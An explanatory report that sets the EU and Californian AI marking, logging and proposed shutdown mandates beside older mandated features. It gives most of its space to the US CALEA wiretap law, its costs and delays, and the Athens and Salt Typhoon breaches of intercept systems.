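# What past mandated design features predict for requiring safety capabilities in AI models

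## What does it mean to require a safety capability in an AI model?

A mandated design feature is a function that a product has because a government required or arranged it, not because the buyer asked for it. For example, American telephone networks contain equipment for court-ordered wiretaps, and many colour laser printers mark every page with a faint pattern that can identify the printer. Such features mostly serve someone other than the buyer, such as the police, a central bank worried about forged notes or the public.

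Legislators have begun to require safety capabilities in artificial intelligence (AI) systems. The European Union and California now require companies whose AI systems generate pictures, sound or video to mark the output so that software can identify where it came from. EU law will also require the makers of some AI systems to build in automatic record-keeping, and a bill in the US Congress would require the largest providers to maintain the ability to shut down their models. The marking rules have applied only since August 2026 and the other two do not apply yet, so there is little direct evidence of how they work. The older mandates have a record that goes back more than thirty years, but how well it applies to AI depends on what the AI rules require and who must comply.

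### Design, performance and conduct

A government that wants fewer road deaths can mandate a design feature, such as seat belts in every new car. It can instead set a performance standard, such as a limit on the blow to a dummy's head in a test crash, and let the manufacturer decide how to meet it. Or it can impose a duty on conduct, such as a speed limit for drivers.

The choice between a design rule, a performance standard and a duty on conduct affects who carries the burden and what can go wrong. An inspector can check compliance with a design rule by looking for the required feature, but a manufacturer can comply with a feature that achieves very little. A performance standard leaves room for better methods, but it requires someone to know how to measure the result, which is often difficult in AI. A duty on conduct costs the manufacturer nothing and leaves the state to catch offenders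 one at a time.

The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, has examples of each. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the 2024 Act in July 2026 to ban AI systems that produce realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. A company that sells a general image generator complies if it has adequate safeguards that reliably prevent such images, and it may choose among methods such as cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse and filtering prompts. That is close to a performance standard. Someone who merely uses the generator breaks the ban only by using it to make such images, so for users the ban is a duty on conduct. The Act's marking rule is a design requirement, because the output must carry a machine-readable mark even when the picture is harmless and deceives nobody. Digital Policy Alert's *California AI Transparency Act (SB 942) enters into force*,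 an entry in a database of technology rules, also classes California's marking law as a "design requirement".

Real rules usually mix design and performance standards. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025), which amended that Californian law, describes a hidden mark that must be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove" as far as technology allows, so its design rule includes a small performance standard. The shutdown bill in Congress lists what a provider must be able to do but doesn't specify the mechanism. Both requirements still count as mandated design features because the provider must include the function.

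### Marking, logging and shutdown

Provenance marking means putting a machine-readable sign in content, or attaching one to it, to show where the content came from. The two main techniques are watermarks and signed metadata. A watermark is a signal hidden in the content itself, such as a statistical pattern in the choice of words or pixels, that detection software can look for. Signed metadata is information attached to the file, such as the name of the system that made it, with a cryptographic signature that exposes any later change. The metadata is easy to remove altogether, since a screenshot of a picture doesn't include it. Marking is meant to address deception. The Office of Senator Josh Becker's *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026), a statement from one of the law's backers, lists faked images and audio of election candidates and the cloned voices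 of relatives in telephone scams, and puts the cost of such scams to Americans at more than $1 billion a year. A mark helps viewers who check for it but doesn't stop anyone from making a fake, and the statement concedes that transparency alone cannot prevent fraud or election misinformation.

A logging requirement is a duty to record automatically what an AI system did and to keep the record for a set time. A recruitment system's log might hold the time of each run, the application it scored and the score. Logging does not stop a bad decision as it is made, but it helps later, when a rejected applicant complains or an investigator wants to know why a system failed. In the EU the duty applies to "high-risk" systems, a legal category with two branches. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) lists the fields in the first branch as employment, education, law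 enforcement, migration, essential services and the courts. The second branch covers AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. The EU justifies its rules for high-risk systems by citing bias, unpredictable behaviour and a lack of transparency. Logging is directly relevant to the lack of transparency, but it helps with bias only if somebody reads the logs.

A shutdown capability is the technical means to stop a model running, cut off its users or reduce its capacity. Stopping a model means halting inference, the computation that turns a request into an answer. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) also includes milder steps a provider could take, such as slowing the model, disabling one of its abilities or moving customers back to an earlier version. The bill's sponsors want a way to halt AI systems that can cause catastrophic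 harm, according to the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). Such harm is much larger and much rarer than a scam. Nobody can judge a shutdown capability by everyday results, because on most days it isn't used.

### Who holds the weights

Most of these mechanisms sit outside the model. A model is a large file of numbers, called parameters or weights, that training has adjusted until the model gives useful answers. An AI system is the model together with the software around it, and that software usually attaches the metadata, writes the log and stops the system when ordered to. Some kinds of watermark are an exception, because engineers can train them into the weights.

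So whether a required safety capability stays in place depends largely on who runs the software. A hosted model stays on its provider's computers and users reach it over a network, so the provider can mark each answer, log each request and close any account. With an open-weight model, anyone can download, run and alter the weights. A person with a copy can delete the marking step and keep no log. The original developer can stop offering the file but cannot switch off copies people have already downloaded.

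Legislators have responded to this in different ways. Under its ban on sexual images, the European Union expects providers that keep "effective control" of a system, for instance through a website, to do more monitoring for misuse, and a provider's duty to correct problems depends partly on how it released the system. The House bill's shutdown duty applies only to companies that offer a model through a hosted service or a similar interface. California's 2025 amendments regulate distributors instead. From January 2027, a website that offers weights for download may not knowingly supply a generative system that fails to mark its output. The House approach is the easiest to enforce, but it doesn't cover a company that only publishes its weights.

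### What is law in December 2026

The EU had planned for marking to begin on 2 August 2026, together with the duties for high-risk systems in the first branch, including logging. High-risk systems inside regulated products were to follow a year later. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation published in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026, moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the first branch and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. The EU said that the technical standards were late, that member states had been slow to set up their supervisory authorities, and that keeping the old date risked raising costs significantly. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the European Commission had proposed to start the countdown to these duties only once it had confirmed that standards and other tools were available. Parliament and the Council,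 which represents the member states, rejected that and insisted on fixed dates.

The deadline for marking output did not change for new generative systems. Those already on the market before 2 August 2026 got four more months, until 2 December 2026. The Commission and the Council had originally wanted six months, and Parliament three. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* confirms these dates. The grace period has now ended, and *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) gives the maximum fine for unmarked output as €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

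The rule for existing high-risk systems is far more generous. If a provider lawfully sold at least one unit of a type and model before the new date, it may keep selling that model without meeting the high-risk duties until it significantly changes the design. An employer could therefore still be using a recruitment system in 2030 that doesn't keep the required logs. Commercial software changes often, which should limit the effect. For systems meant for public authorities, the European Union set a final deadline of 2 August 2030, whether or not the design changes.

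California also postponed its law, the AI Transparency Act. The legislature passed it in 2024 and later moved its start from January 2026 to 2 August 2026. At first the Act covered only generative systems with more than a million monthly users. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) reports that a later law, SB 1000, removed that threshold on 30 September 2026 with immediate effect and rewrote many of the duties. The governor signed a separate bill on large online platforms the same day. Its text is in *AB 2713* (2026), from the legislation tracker GovBuddy.

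| Applies from | Where | Requirement | Status on 5 December 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | EU | Providers of new generative systems mark synthetic text, images, audio and video | In force | European Commission |
| 2 August 2026 | California | Providers of generative systems mark images, audio and video | In force; since 30 September for providers of any size | Morrison Foerster |
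| 2 December 2026 | EU | The EU marking duty reaches generative systems on the market before August 2026 | In force | European Union |
| 1 January 2027 | California | Large platforms detect provenance data, show it to users and do not knowingly strip it | Law, not yet applicable | GovBuddy |
| 1 January 2027 | California | Download sites do not knowingly offer generative systems that leave output unmarked | Passed in 2025, before the SB 1000 revision | California Legislature |
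| 2 December 2027 | EU | Logging and other duties for high-risk systems in fields such as employment and policing | Law; original date 2 August 2026 | European Commission |
| 1 January 2028 | California | New cameras, phones and recorders can mark what they capture | Passed in 2025, before the SB 1000 revision | California Legislature |
| 2 August 2028 | EU | Logging and other duties for high-risk AI in regulated products | Law; original date 2 August 2027 | European Commission |
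| No date | United States | Largest providers of hosted models maintain a shutdown capability | Proposed; sponsors announced the bill on 23 July 2026 | Office of Congressman Ted Lieu |

### Three precedents and five questions

The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994 (CALEA) is the US law that requires telephone carriers to build in the ability to wiretap. Lawful intercept is the equipment and software a carrier uses to conduct a court-ordered wiretap.

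Printer tracking dots are a faint pattern, usually yellow, that investigators can use to trace a page to the colour laser printer that printed it. Manufacturers added them under quiet arrangements with governments, and for years most buyers did not know about them.

The broadcast flag was a marker in a digital television signal. In 2003 the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates US broadcasting, adopted a rule requiring receivers to limit redistribution of programmes that carried the flag. A federal court struck down the rule in 2005, before it took effect.

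These cases are well known partly because they caused trouble, so they are a biased sample, and any pattern in them needs to be checked against mandated features that attracted less notice. The same five questions apply to every case, old or new. One is about cost, meaning how much the feature adds to the price of the product or service, and whether the maker, the customer or the taxpayer pays. Another is about circumvention, meaning how much skill it takes to remove, disable or avoid the feature, and whether the people the rule is aimed at have that skill. Their skill matters because a mark that stops only careless forgers may still be worth having.

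Security side effects are new risks that the feature adds to the product. A function that lets the authorities listen to calls, read messages or switch off a device may let an intruder do the same. Open-source evasion is a form of circumvention in which people avoid the feature by running a version of the product whose code or weights they are free to change. It needs its own category because one person can remove the feature and give the altered copy to everybody else. Finally, legal survival depends on whether the body that imposed the requirement had the power to do so, and whether the requirement withstands a challenge under constitutional rights such as free speech and privacy.

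## What did the US wiretap mandate require, and who paid for it?

For most of the twentieth century, police could tap an American telephone without requiring any change to its design. *EncryptionCongress mod (Apple + CALEA)* (Hurwitz, 2017) describes how investigators connected directly to the network, cheaply and without the target noticing. They had to listen live because a call left no record to search afterwards.

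Digital networks, mobile phones and new calling features made wiretapping harder. A tap on a suspect's home line misses calls forwarded to another number. The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) told Congress of 183 cases in which technical obstacles had kept police from fully carrying out a surveillance order. The D.C. Circuit's *United States Telecom Association v. Federal Communications Commission* (2000), an appeals ruling on the law that followed, attributes most of these obstacles to cellular systems that could handle too few taps at once and to features such as call forwarding and speed dialling.

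Congress enacted CALEA in October 1994 to preserve what police could already do, and left the rules for getting a court order unchanged. Under those rules, police need a warrant to listen to a conversation, and the judge must find probable cause and conclude that ordinary methods have failed, would probably fail or are too dangerous. To collect only the numbers a suspect dials, with a device called a pen register, police need an order that rests on little more than an officer's certification that the information is relevant.

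### What carriers had to be able to do

Section 103 of the U.S. Congress' *Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act* (1994) lists four things that a carrier's equipment must be capable of:

1. Isolating one subscriber's communications from everybody else's, so that the government can intercept all of them as they happen.
2. Isolating "call-identifying information", meaning the dialling and signalling data that shows a call's origin, direction, destination or termination, where this is reasonably available to the carrier.
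3. Delivering both in a format that the government can send over its own lines to somewhere other than the carrier's premises.
4. Doing all of this unobtrusively, while protecting the secrecy of the tap and the privacy of communications that the order doesn't cover.

Section 105 also requires lawful authorisation and the active involvement of a carrier employee before a tap inside the carrier's switching premises can start. Intruders have still got into some intercept systems despite this precaution.

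The mandate is closer to a performance standard than a design rule. Congress described what the network had to be able to do and left the engineering to the industry. It also gave police no power under the Act to require a specific design or ban a new service.

Carriers also got a safe harbour, under which a carrier that follows a standard published by an industry body counts as compliant. Anyone who thinks the standard is deficient can ask the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to set a different one. Carriers must comply with section 103 even if no standard exists.

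The Act exempts private networks and "information services" such as email. A carrier must decrypt a customer's messages only if it supplied the encryption and has the information needed to undo it. Hurwitz explains that the government gave up trying to regulate encryption through CALEA because it believed in 1994 that the standardised encryption system it had created dealt with the immediate problem. As a result, a customer can defeat a tap by encrypting a call independently of the carrier.

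### The fight over the extra features

The work started late. *Status of CALEA Implementation* (1996), a review by Congress's audit office, the GAO, reported that as of April 1996 the FBI had not finalised its requirements or paid any carrier. The FBI published a full set of requirements that June. The Telecommunications Industry Association, a standards body, issued its own standard in December 1997, ten months before carriers had to comply.

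Privacy groups said this standard, known as the J-Standard, gave police too much information. It required carriers to report which antenna tower a mobile phone was using, and the groups feared that its rules on packet data would let police read content with only a pen register order. The Justice Department and the FBI said the standard didn't give them enough, and asked the FCC to add nine features, which became known as the punch list. These included signals showing who had joined or left a conference call, and any digits a suspect dialled after the call connected.

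The FCC's *Third Report and Order* (1999) kept the tower locations and packet data and added six of the nine punch list features. To gauge cost, the FCC used revenue forecasts from five manufacturers, which expected to earn $916 million from the J-Standard and $414 million from the punch list. The FCC conceded that carriers would have other costs, but did not think the punch list expensive enough to reject automatically.

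Industry associations and privacy groups sued together, and on 15 August 2000 the D.C. Circuit struck out four of the six added features and sent them back to the FCC. The judges objected that the FCC had never explained how a busy signal or a hold tone identifies the "origin" or "termination" of a call, or why raising the standard's cost by more than 45% was acceptable. When they asked whether 90% would have been too much, the FCC's lawyer called it "a line-drawing exercise". The court did not hold that CALEA excluded the features.

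The digits dialled after connection also raised a privacy problem. They may be a phone number the suspect is calling through a calling card, but they may also be a bank account number, a voicemail password or a prescription number. The FCC knew that carriers could not separate phone numbers from the rest, but still required them to be able to hand over every digit on a pen register order. The court did uphold the tower location requirement, because the FCC had tied it to the wording of the Act and accepted that police would need more than a pen register order to get the locations. It also upheld the packet data requirement.

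In April 2002 the FCC's *Order on Remand* restored all four features. The trade publication RCR Wireless reported the government's argument, which the industry disputed, that many of the upgrade costs would arise with or without the extra features. The court case had delayed the FBI by about twenty months, but the FBI kept every feature it had won in 1999.

This long dispute concerned a small part of the system. The telephone company Qwest estimated that the J-Standard already supplied about 95% of the capabilities CALEA required. Yet *The Implementation of the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act* (2006), an audit by the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General, identifies the slow and litigious development of standards as the main reason implementation in wired networks was still incomplete. Carriers told the auditors that the FBI wanted everything at once and should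 have begun with a basic set of capabilities. The FBI answered that it had only one vote in the standards groups and that the industry regularly outvoted it. Both complaints seem fair, and both result from letting companies that would pay much of the cost define compliance.

### Who paid

Under CALEA, who paid for compliance depended on when the equipment was installed. For equipment installed by 1 January 1995, the government could pay the carrier's reasonable costs. If it did not, the equipment counted as compliant until the carrier replaced or significantly upgraded it. Carriers had to pay to make newer equipment comply, unless the FCC found that compliance was not "reasonably achievable". In that case, the government could pay the extra cost or excuse the carrier.

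Congress authorised $500 million as a compromise between two estimates, neither of which was based on much formal engineering analysis. Before the Act passed, the industry predicted a cost of $3 billion to $5 billion and the FBI's director predicted $500 million to $1 billion, according to the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *Implementation of the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act* (2004).

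The FBI spent most of the money on software. It bought nationwide licences from the manufacturers for about $447 million, after bargaining the price down from $734 million. Carriers then received the software free for new switches (the computers that connect calls) as well as old ones, so taxpayers covered part of a cost that the Act had assigned to the industry. The manufacturers would not supply adequate cost data, and the auditors said repeatedly that they could not judge whether the price was reasonable.

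| Who paid | For what | Amount | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal government | Software licences | About $450 million | Inspector General, 2006 |
| Federal government | Running the programme | About $93 million | Inspector General, 2006 |
| Federal government | The FBI's own stopgap methods for switches without a CALEA solution | More than $40 million | Inspector General, 2006 |
| Federal government | Activating the software on older Verizon and BellSouth switches | $4.5 million | Inspector General, 2008 |
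| Two wireless carriers | Their own compliance (unaudited) | About $14 million and $40 million | Inspector General, 2006 |
| Police | One tap with CALEA features | About $2,200, against $250 for a traditional tap | Inspector General, 2006 |

The federal items total almost $590 million, which is already above the low end of the FBI director's range, and the system they paid for was incomplete. The audits give no industry-wide total for what carriers spent, so they don't show whether the industry's $3 billion figure was exaggerated. The reported cost per switch varied widely. One wired carrier put it at nearly $24,000 and another at over $33,000, while the FBI got two carriers to activate the software on older switches for about $2,500 each.

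The fee for each tap was the police's biggest complaint. Carriers refused to itemise their bills, and one told the auditors that it used the fees to recover hardware and software costs, which the Justice Department considered unlawful. Police also had to buy equipment to receive the data. One Californian agency would have needed dedicated lines to about 225 switches, costing roughly $292,500, and kept using traditional taps instead. Of the agencies the auditors surveyed, 82 conducted electronic surveillance, and 31 of those said that carriers' charges limited how many taps they ran.

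### Eight years of extensions

The Act gave carriers four years to comply, until 25 October 1998. No available technology met even the J-Standard by then, so the FCC moved the deadline to 30 June 2000 and called it firm, but that deadline slipped too. The FBI encouraged extensions that it later complained about. It offered to support them for carriers that shared their deployment schedules and did not delay deployment in the areas where police wiretapped most. About 1,400 carriers applied for an extension to June 2002, 607 to June 2004 and some 400 to June 2006.

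A court could fine a carrier up to $10,000 a day for disobeying an enforcement order, but by 2006 the government had never asked for such an order. An industry representative told the auditors that the government must therefore never have lost important evidence because a carrier failed to comply. Local police, however, said they didn't bother to seek a wiretap order when they knew the carrier couldn't carry it out.

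The FBI estimated in 2006 that carriers had activated the software on 10 to 20% of wired switches, about 50% of pre-1995 wireless switches, and 90% of newer wireless switches. The auditors would not vouch for these figures because carriers did not have to report compliance and even the FCC did not know how many carriers existed.

The rule on older equipment gave carriers a reason to wait. Five wired carriers told the auditors that all 1,285 of their newer switches complied, but only 39% of their 4,135 older ones did. Several said they were waiting for the FBI to pay. One carrier had asked for $170 million, a figure the FBI called completely unjustified. The EU's exemption for high-risk AI systems already on sale similarly lasts until their design changes significantly.

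Installing the software did not always enable carriers to carry out wiretaps. *Implementation of the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act* (2008), by the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General, describes a December 2005 FBI survey in which carriers reported on 3,858 switches, about 19% of the national total. Nearly 40% of the reported switches could not produce a compliant tap. Most of those, 1,210 switches, had the software installed and activated but no staff trained to use it. Congress took back more than $40 million from the fund in 2007, and the fund held $5,037 at the end of that year.

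### Broadband and internet telephony

While the FBI was still paying for wired switches, calls were moving to the internet. CALEA's exemption for information services seemed to cover internet calls, but the law also lets the FCC treat a service as a telephone carrier if it replaces a substantial part of local telephone service. In March 2004, the Justice Department petitioned the FCC to clarify which newer services CALEA covered. The FCC extended the law to broadband and internet telephony providers in 2005 and gave them until 14 May 2007 to comply. The courts upheld the extension in 2006.

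Universities, many of which run large networks, had predicted heavy costs. The 2008 audit doesn't record what they or the commercial broadband companies ended up paying. The closest available figures come from an internet telephony provider that the auditors interviewed for the 2006 report. It had agreed to pay a contractor about $100,000 to develop its intercept system, then $14,000 to $15,000 a month, plus $2,000 for each intercept. Those fees are trivial for a national carrier but not for a small one that may never receive a wiretap order.

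Results on the new networks were mixed. The FBI tested intercept systems at 12 providers between 2005 and 2007, and the auditors reviewed 50 defects from four of the tests. One system missed some of the target's communications. Another could start a tap only if the target's modem and computer were already on.

### Did the law preserve wiretapping?

The FBI argues that without CALEA, court orders would have become worthless as networks changed. Where the software worked, police and carriers agreed that it helped. Previously, both had to send people to the switch to set up a tap, and the data could take several weeks to arrive. With CALEA, a carrier could set up a tap remotely, often within a day, and run more taps at once. Compliance was also highest for portable devices such as mobile phones, which accounted for 88% of the wiretaps that courts authorised in 2004.

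The federal courts publish an annual count of wiretaps, which the Inspector General's 2004 audit reproduces for the years after the Act passed:

| Year | Taps authorised | Taps installed |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 1,058 | 1,024 |
| 1996 | 1,150 | 1,035 |
| 1997 | 1,186 | 1,094 |
| 1998 | 1,331 | 1,245 |
| 1999 | 1,350 | 1,277 |
| 2000 | 1,190 | 1,139 |
| 2001 | 1,491 | 1,405 |
| 2002 | 1,359 | 1,273 |

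Authorised wiretaps rose by 28% over the period as telephones went digital, and the average cost of a tap stayed between about $48,000 and $61,000. But these figures are weak evidence that CALEA helped. Almost all of the net increase came by 1999, before the extended deadline for even the basic standard, when few carriers can have had the software running. Taps might nonetheless have fallen without the law, especially after 2000 as more suspects used mobile phones.

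The count also excludes pen registers, which were at the centre of the punch list dispute, and taps under the separate law on foreign intelligence. Most importantly, it excludes taps that police wanted but never attempted, because nobody has to report those. The FBI could not show how far the delays had hampered investigations when the auditors asked.

Push-to-talk, which turns a mobile phone into a walkie-talkie, provides better evidence for the FBI's position. Some wireless carriers launched the service without a way to tap it. Of the 23 failed intercepts in the case examples the FBI gave the auditors, 16 involved push-to-talk. The FBI chose the examples, so they don't show how common the problem was, but they suggest that without a mandate some new services would have reached the market with no way to carry out a court order.

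Wired switches had the worst compliance, and the FBI intended to spend its remaining money on them, but none of the failures in the file involved a wired line. At four wired carriers in areas with heavy wiretapping, from under 1% to about 6% of intercept orders required CALEA features. The share was low partly because of price and partly because many investigations needed only a traditional tap.

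Suspects could evade the system even where it worked. In an FBI survey of 120 officers in 2003 and 2004, 64% said that criminals could evade electronic surveillance, citing mainly wireless phones and the internet. The FBI described internet cafés, calling cards and toll-free numbers, which take no technical skill to use, as a "technologically unsolvable problem".

For many local police forces, money was a bigger obstacle than missing equipment. The auditors also surveyed 641 agencies that had done no electronic surveillance in 2004. Most said they had not needed it, but 146 said they could not afford it, and only eight said a carrier had been unable to conduct it.

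## Did built-in wiretap access make telephone networks less secure?

CALEA required American carriers to be able to copy a customer's calls remotely, without the customer noticing. An intruder who gains control of the same equipment can do this too, a risk security specialists have long warned about. In Greece in 2004, intruders used a telephone company's own intercept software to tap the prime minister's phone. In 2024, hackers linked to China reached the intercept systems of several American carriers.

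### What an intruder gains

The Swedish manufacturer Ericsson made the switches in the Greek case. Prevelakis and Spinellis's *The Athens Affair* (2007) explains how these switches carry out a lawful tap. The carrier receives a court order, and its staff enter the target's number in a management program, which passes the request to a second program inside the switch. When the target makes a call, the switch software copies the conversation into a separate stream and sends it down a line to the police, while the original call goes through as usual.

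The management program keeps a list of the taps that staff have requested, and the switch keeps a list of the taps that are running. An auditor can catch an intruder by comparing the two, because a tap that appears only on the switch's list is a strong sign that somebody is listening without permission.

A spy who gains access to a switch's wiretap function can copy calls on any number the switch handles. The callers get no sign of it, because a lawful tap has to be secret. A foreign intelligence service can also read the lists of wiretap targets to learn which of its agents the police are watching, and warn them.

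Lawful interception also works only if the carrier can listen to the calls. A mobile network encrypts the radio link between the phone and the base station, but the call crosses the carrier's core network unencrypted. End-to-end encryption would stop an intruder at the switch from listening, but Prevelakis and Spinellis point out that it would also make legal wiretaps very difficult.

### The Athens wiretaps

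In August 2004, days before the Athens Olympics, unknown intruders planted software in the switches of Vodafone Greece, the country's largest mobile carrier. Over the next seven months, the software copied calls from about 100 phones to mobile phones the intruders controlled. The victims included the prime minister and his wife, the ministers of defence, foreign affairs and justice, the mayor of Athens, senior navy staff, peace activists and an employee of the US embassy. Nobody knows how many of the calls the intruders recorded or listened to.

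Prevelakis and Spinellis reconstructed the sequence from parliamentary testimony and technical documents:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Early 2003 | Vodafone upgrades its switches to Ericsson software that includes the call-copying function |
| June 2004 | The intruders register the first of 14 phones that will receive the copied calls |
| 4–10 August 2004 | They install their software in three exchanges |
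| October 2004 | They install it in a fourth |
| 24 January 2005 | They update the software, which by accident stops some text messages from arriving |
| 4 March 2005 | Ericsson, investigating the lost messages, tells Vodafone about the unauthorised software |
| 8 March 2005 | Vodafone's chief executive orders staff to remove it |
| 10 March 2005 | The chief executive informs the government |
| 2 February 2006 | The government gives details of the case at a press conference |
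| 14 December 2006 | The Greek communications privacy authority fines Vodafone €76 million |

Ericsson had already supplied the code that copies calls, so the intruders did not have to write it. They altered 29 blocks of the switch's code so that it would start taps directly, bypassing the management program that would have recorded them. Their software kept its list of tapped numbers in a hidden area of memory. It also changed the switch's commands so that typing six spaces after a harmless instruction turned off the activity log. Investigators estimated that the intruders' software took the equivalent of 6,500 lines of code, in a programming language that few people outside Ericsson and its contractors knew.

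CALEA, an American law, did not apply to Vodafone Greece, so the case is at most indirect evidence against it. The company had not bought Ericsson's lawful intercept option. Ericsson sold the program for managing interception separately but included the call-copying software in a general upgrade. Schneier (2006), in *Greek Wiretapping Scandal*, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that carriers had to pay Ericsson millions of dollars for the extra hardware, software and passwords needed to activate interception. The Greek decree on lawful interception procedures took effect on 10 March 2005, two days after Vodafone's chief executive had ordered the rogue software's removal.

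The case is still relevant to mandates, though less directly. Demand from governments in many countries gave Ericsson a reason to write intercept software, which then reached Vodafone, a carrier that had no use for it. Vodafone was worse off than a carrier with the complete product because it had a working wiretap function but no management program, and therefore no list of authorised taps to compare with the taps in the switch.

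Spinellis's *A Phone Exchange Rootkit* reports that security researchers Matt Blaze and Steven Bellovin both saw the Vodafone case at the time as evidence that intercept functions in a network become inviting targets. Bellovin also stressed logging and procedure, and Vodafone's record on both was poor. The exchanges kept their activity logs for only five days because billing data needed the space. During the investigation, the company wiped the access logs of two servers in an upgrade and destroyed the visitors' book for one exchange. It also removed the rogue software at once, which warned the intruders, and they switched off their phones before anyone could trace them.

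The taps came to light by luck, through the faulty update in January 2005, and might otherwise have run for much longer. The number of known break-ins to intercept systems is therefore a poor guide to the total.

### Salt Typhoon

Salt Typhoon is a hacking group that US officials describe as sponsored by the Chinese government. In a November 2024 statement, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) confirmed that hackers linked to China had broken into several telecommunications companies. The hackers had stolen customers' call records and compromised the private communications of a small number of people, mostly in government or politics. They had also copied some information that was subject to court-ordered requests from law enforcement. In the statement, the agencies didn't specify whether this was a list of targets, the content of their calls or something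 else.

The following month, a senior FBI official confirmed that the hackers had accessed the "wiretap environment" that carriers maintain under CALEA, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Chinese telecom espionage began with ‘much broader’ aims, officials say* (2024). But the official said this was not necessarily their first point of entry "in all cases". Forensic work on two of the victims had found the hackers on other parts of the network.

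The press has reported more than the agencies have confirmed. The Wall Street Journal broke the story about the wiretap systems in October 2024, and the FCC's *Protecting the Nation’s Communications Systems from Cybersecurity Threats* (2025) repeats its report that the hackers may have had access to them for "months or longer". It also cites a Washington Post report that the hackers may have taken data from Verizon by reconfiguring routers, the machines that direct internet traffic. Nextgov/FCW's *FBI asks public for tips about Salt Typhoon telecom hacks* (2025) reports that the hackers breached several carriers' intercept systems and accessed the communications of Donald Trump and JD Vance.

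The public evidence doesn't support accounts that treat the intercept systems as the cause of the whole affair. *FCC Signals Possible Update to Wiretap Regulations in Light of Massive Breach* (2024), from the privacy group EPIC, describes it as "widely believed" that the hackers succeeded by exploiting what CALEA requires of carriers. The FBI official's statement leaves open the possibility that an intercept system was the way in at some carriers, but no agency has identified a carrier where that happened. It is also unclear whether the hackers ever started a tap or only read records of taps that police had requested. Reading the records would have shown them whom the government was watching, whereas starting taps could have let them listen to anyone.

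More is known about the carriers' defences in general. An FCC order of November 2025 states that the hackers exploited publicly known flaws and other avoidable weaknesses. Axios' *Telcos struggle to boot Chinese hackers from networks* (2024) reports that the guidance the FBI and CISA issued to carriers in December 2024 included keeping logs, listing the devices on the network and changing default passwords. This advice suggests that some carriers were not already taking these basic precautions.

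The government had received a warning about the networks two years earlier. *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* (Gallagher 2026) describes a June 2022 report, commissioned by CISA, that found "major structural vulnerabilities" in American telephone networks. CISA withheld the report for four years, until EPIC obtained it through a lawsuit and published it in November 2026. Senator Ron Wyden argues that earlier publication would have given Congress time to impose security standards and prevent the hacks. His claim is hard to establish. One vulnerability in the report concerned SS7, an old system that telephone networks use to exchange signals. Two former officials told Gallagher that Salt Typhoon did not use SS7 to break in, though one said the hackers had used it for early reconnaissance. General security standards might have covered the weaknesses the hackers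 did use, but only if Congress had passed them and carriers had complied within two years.

The police's own copies of surveillance data are at risk too. In February 2026 the FBI began investigating unusual activity in a system that stores data from pen registers and similar taps. Nextgov/FCW's *Suspected Chinese breach of FBI system exposed surveillance targets’ phone numbers* (2026) reports that the breach exposed numbers the bureau was monitoring. The Justice Department classified it as a "major incident", a formal category in federal security law. This breach is weaker evidence against CALEA than the carrier break-ins, because the FBI would need to store its surveillance results under any system of wiretapping.

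### A security duty that lasted ten months

Section 105 of CALEA requires lawful authorisation and an employee's involvement for "any interception" within a carrier's "switching premises", but the FCC's existing rules under this section deal mainly with the intercept function itself.

On 15 January 2025, five days before a change of administration, the FCC ruled that section 105 also requires carriers to secure their networks against unlawful interception by anyone, including foreign hackers. The FCC relied partly on the word "any" in that section and partly on the law's drafting history. Earlier versions of the bill limited the duty to "court ordered or lawfully authorized" interceptions, but Congress dropped those words.

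The ruling took effect immediately. The FCC warned carriers that they were unlikely to comply without basic precautions, such as giving employees only the access their jobs require, replacing default passwords, adding a second step to logins and fixing known flaws. Carriers had to take these precautions across the whole company because, the FCC reasoned, an intruder could enter through an office computer, a customer website or a supplier, then move through the network to the surveillance systems. The FCC also proposed requiring a wide range of communications companies to certify each year that they had a security plan and were carrying it out.

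Three industry associations petitioned against the ruling in February 2025, and EPIC defended it. In November the FCC, now chaired by Brendan Carr, rescinded the ruling by two votes to one and withdrew the proposed rules.

The majority gave several legal reasons. It held that the FCC can enforce CALEA only through rules it has adopted after public comment, and that enforcing the statute's text directly is up to the courts. It objected that the ruling had stretched a clause about "switching premises" to cover entire networks. It also noted that courts have generally read "intercept" to mean capturing a communication as it happens, whereas measures such as stronger passwords also protect stored data.

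On policy grounds, the majority considered the ruling vague and inflexible because it treated every carrier alike and gave no guidance on which weaknesses to fix first. The majority preferred voluntary cooperation, under which carriers had agreed to fix flaws faster, review who had access to their systems and share information about threats. USTelecom's *Joint Statement on FCC Rescinding Declaratory Ruling on CALEA* (2025), issued with two other industry associations, welcomed the repeal for preserving the "agility" companies need to respond to complex threats.

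Commissioner Anna Gomez dissented, arguing that section 105 does impose a security duty, that nobody can check compliance with voluntary agreements, and that the hack would not have happened if cooperation were enough. The majority declined her proposal to continue the effort through a normal rulemaking with public comment, which would have dealt with the complaints about process and vagueness.

The majority had a serious legal case, because the statute contains the words "within its switching premises" and the January ruling never gave them a clear limit. Its policy case was weaker. The repeal order describes a hack that relied on known flaws and avoidable weaknesses, which the January ruling would have required carriers to address. The order also relied on the industry's own account of its improvements since the hack.

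The confirmed losses included call records and information about court-ordered requests, much of which carriers would have stored. If the majority is right that section 105 covers only live interception at the switch, CALEA requires carriers to maintain wiretap systems but may not require them to protect the stored records those systems produce. Other laws partly fill this gap. For example, some states require reasonable protection of customer data, and federal securities rules require listed companies to disclose serious breaches.

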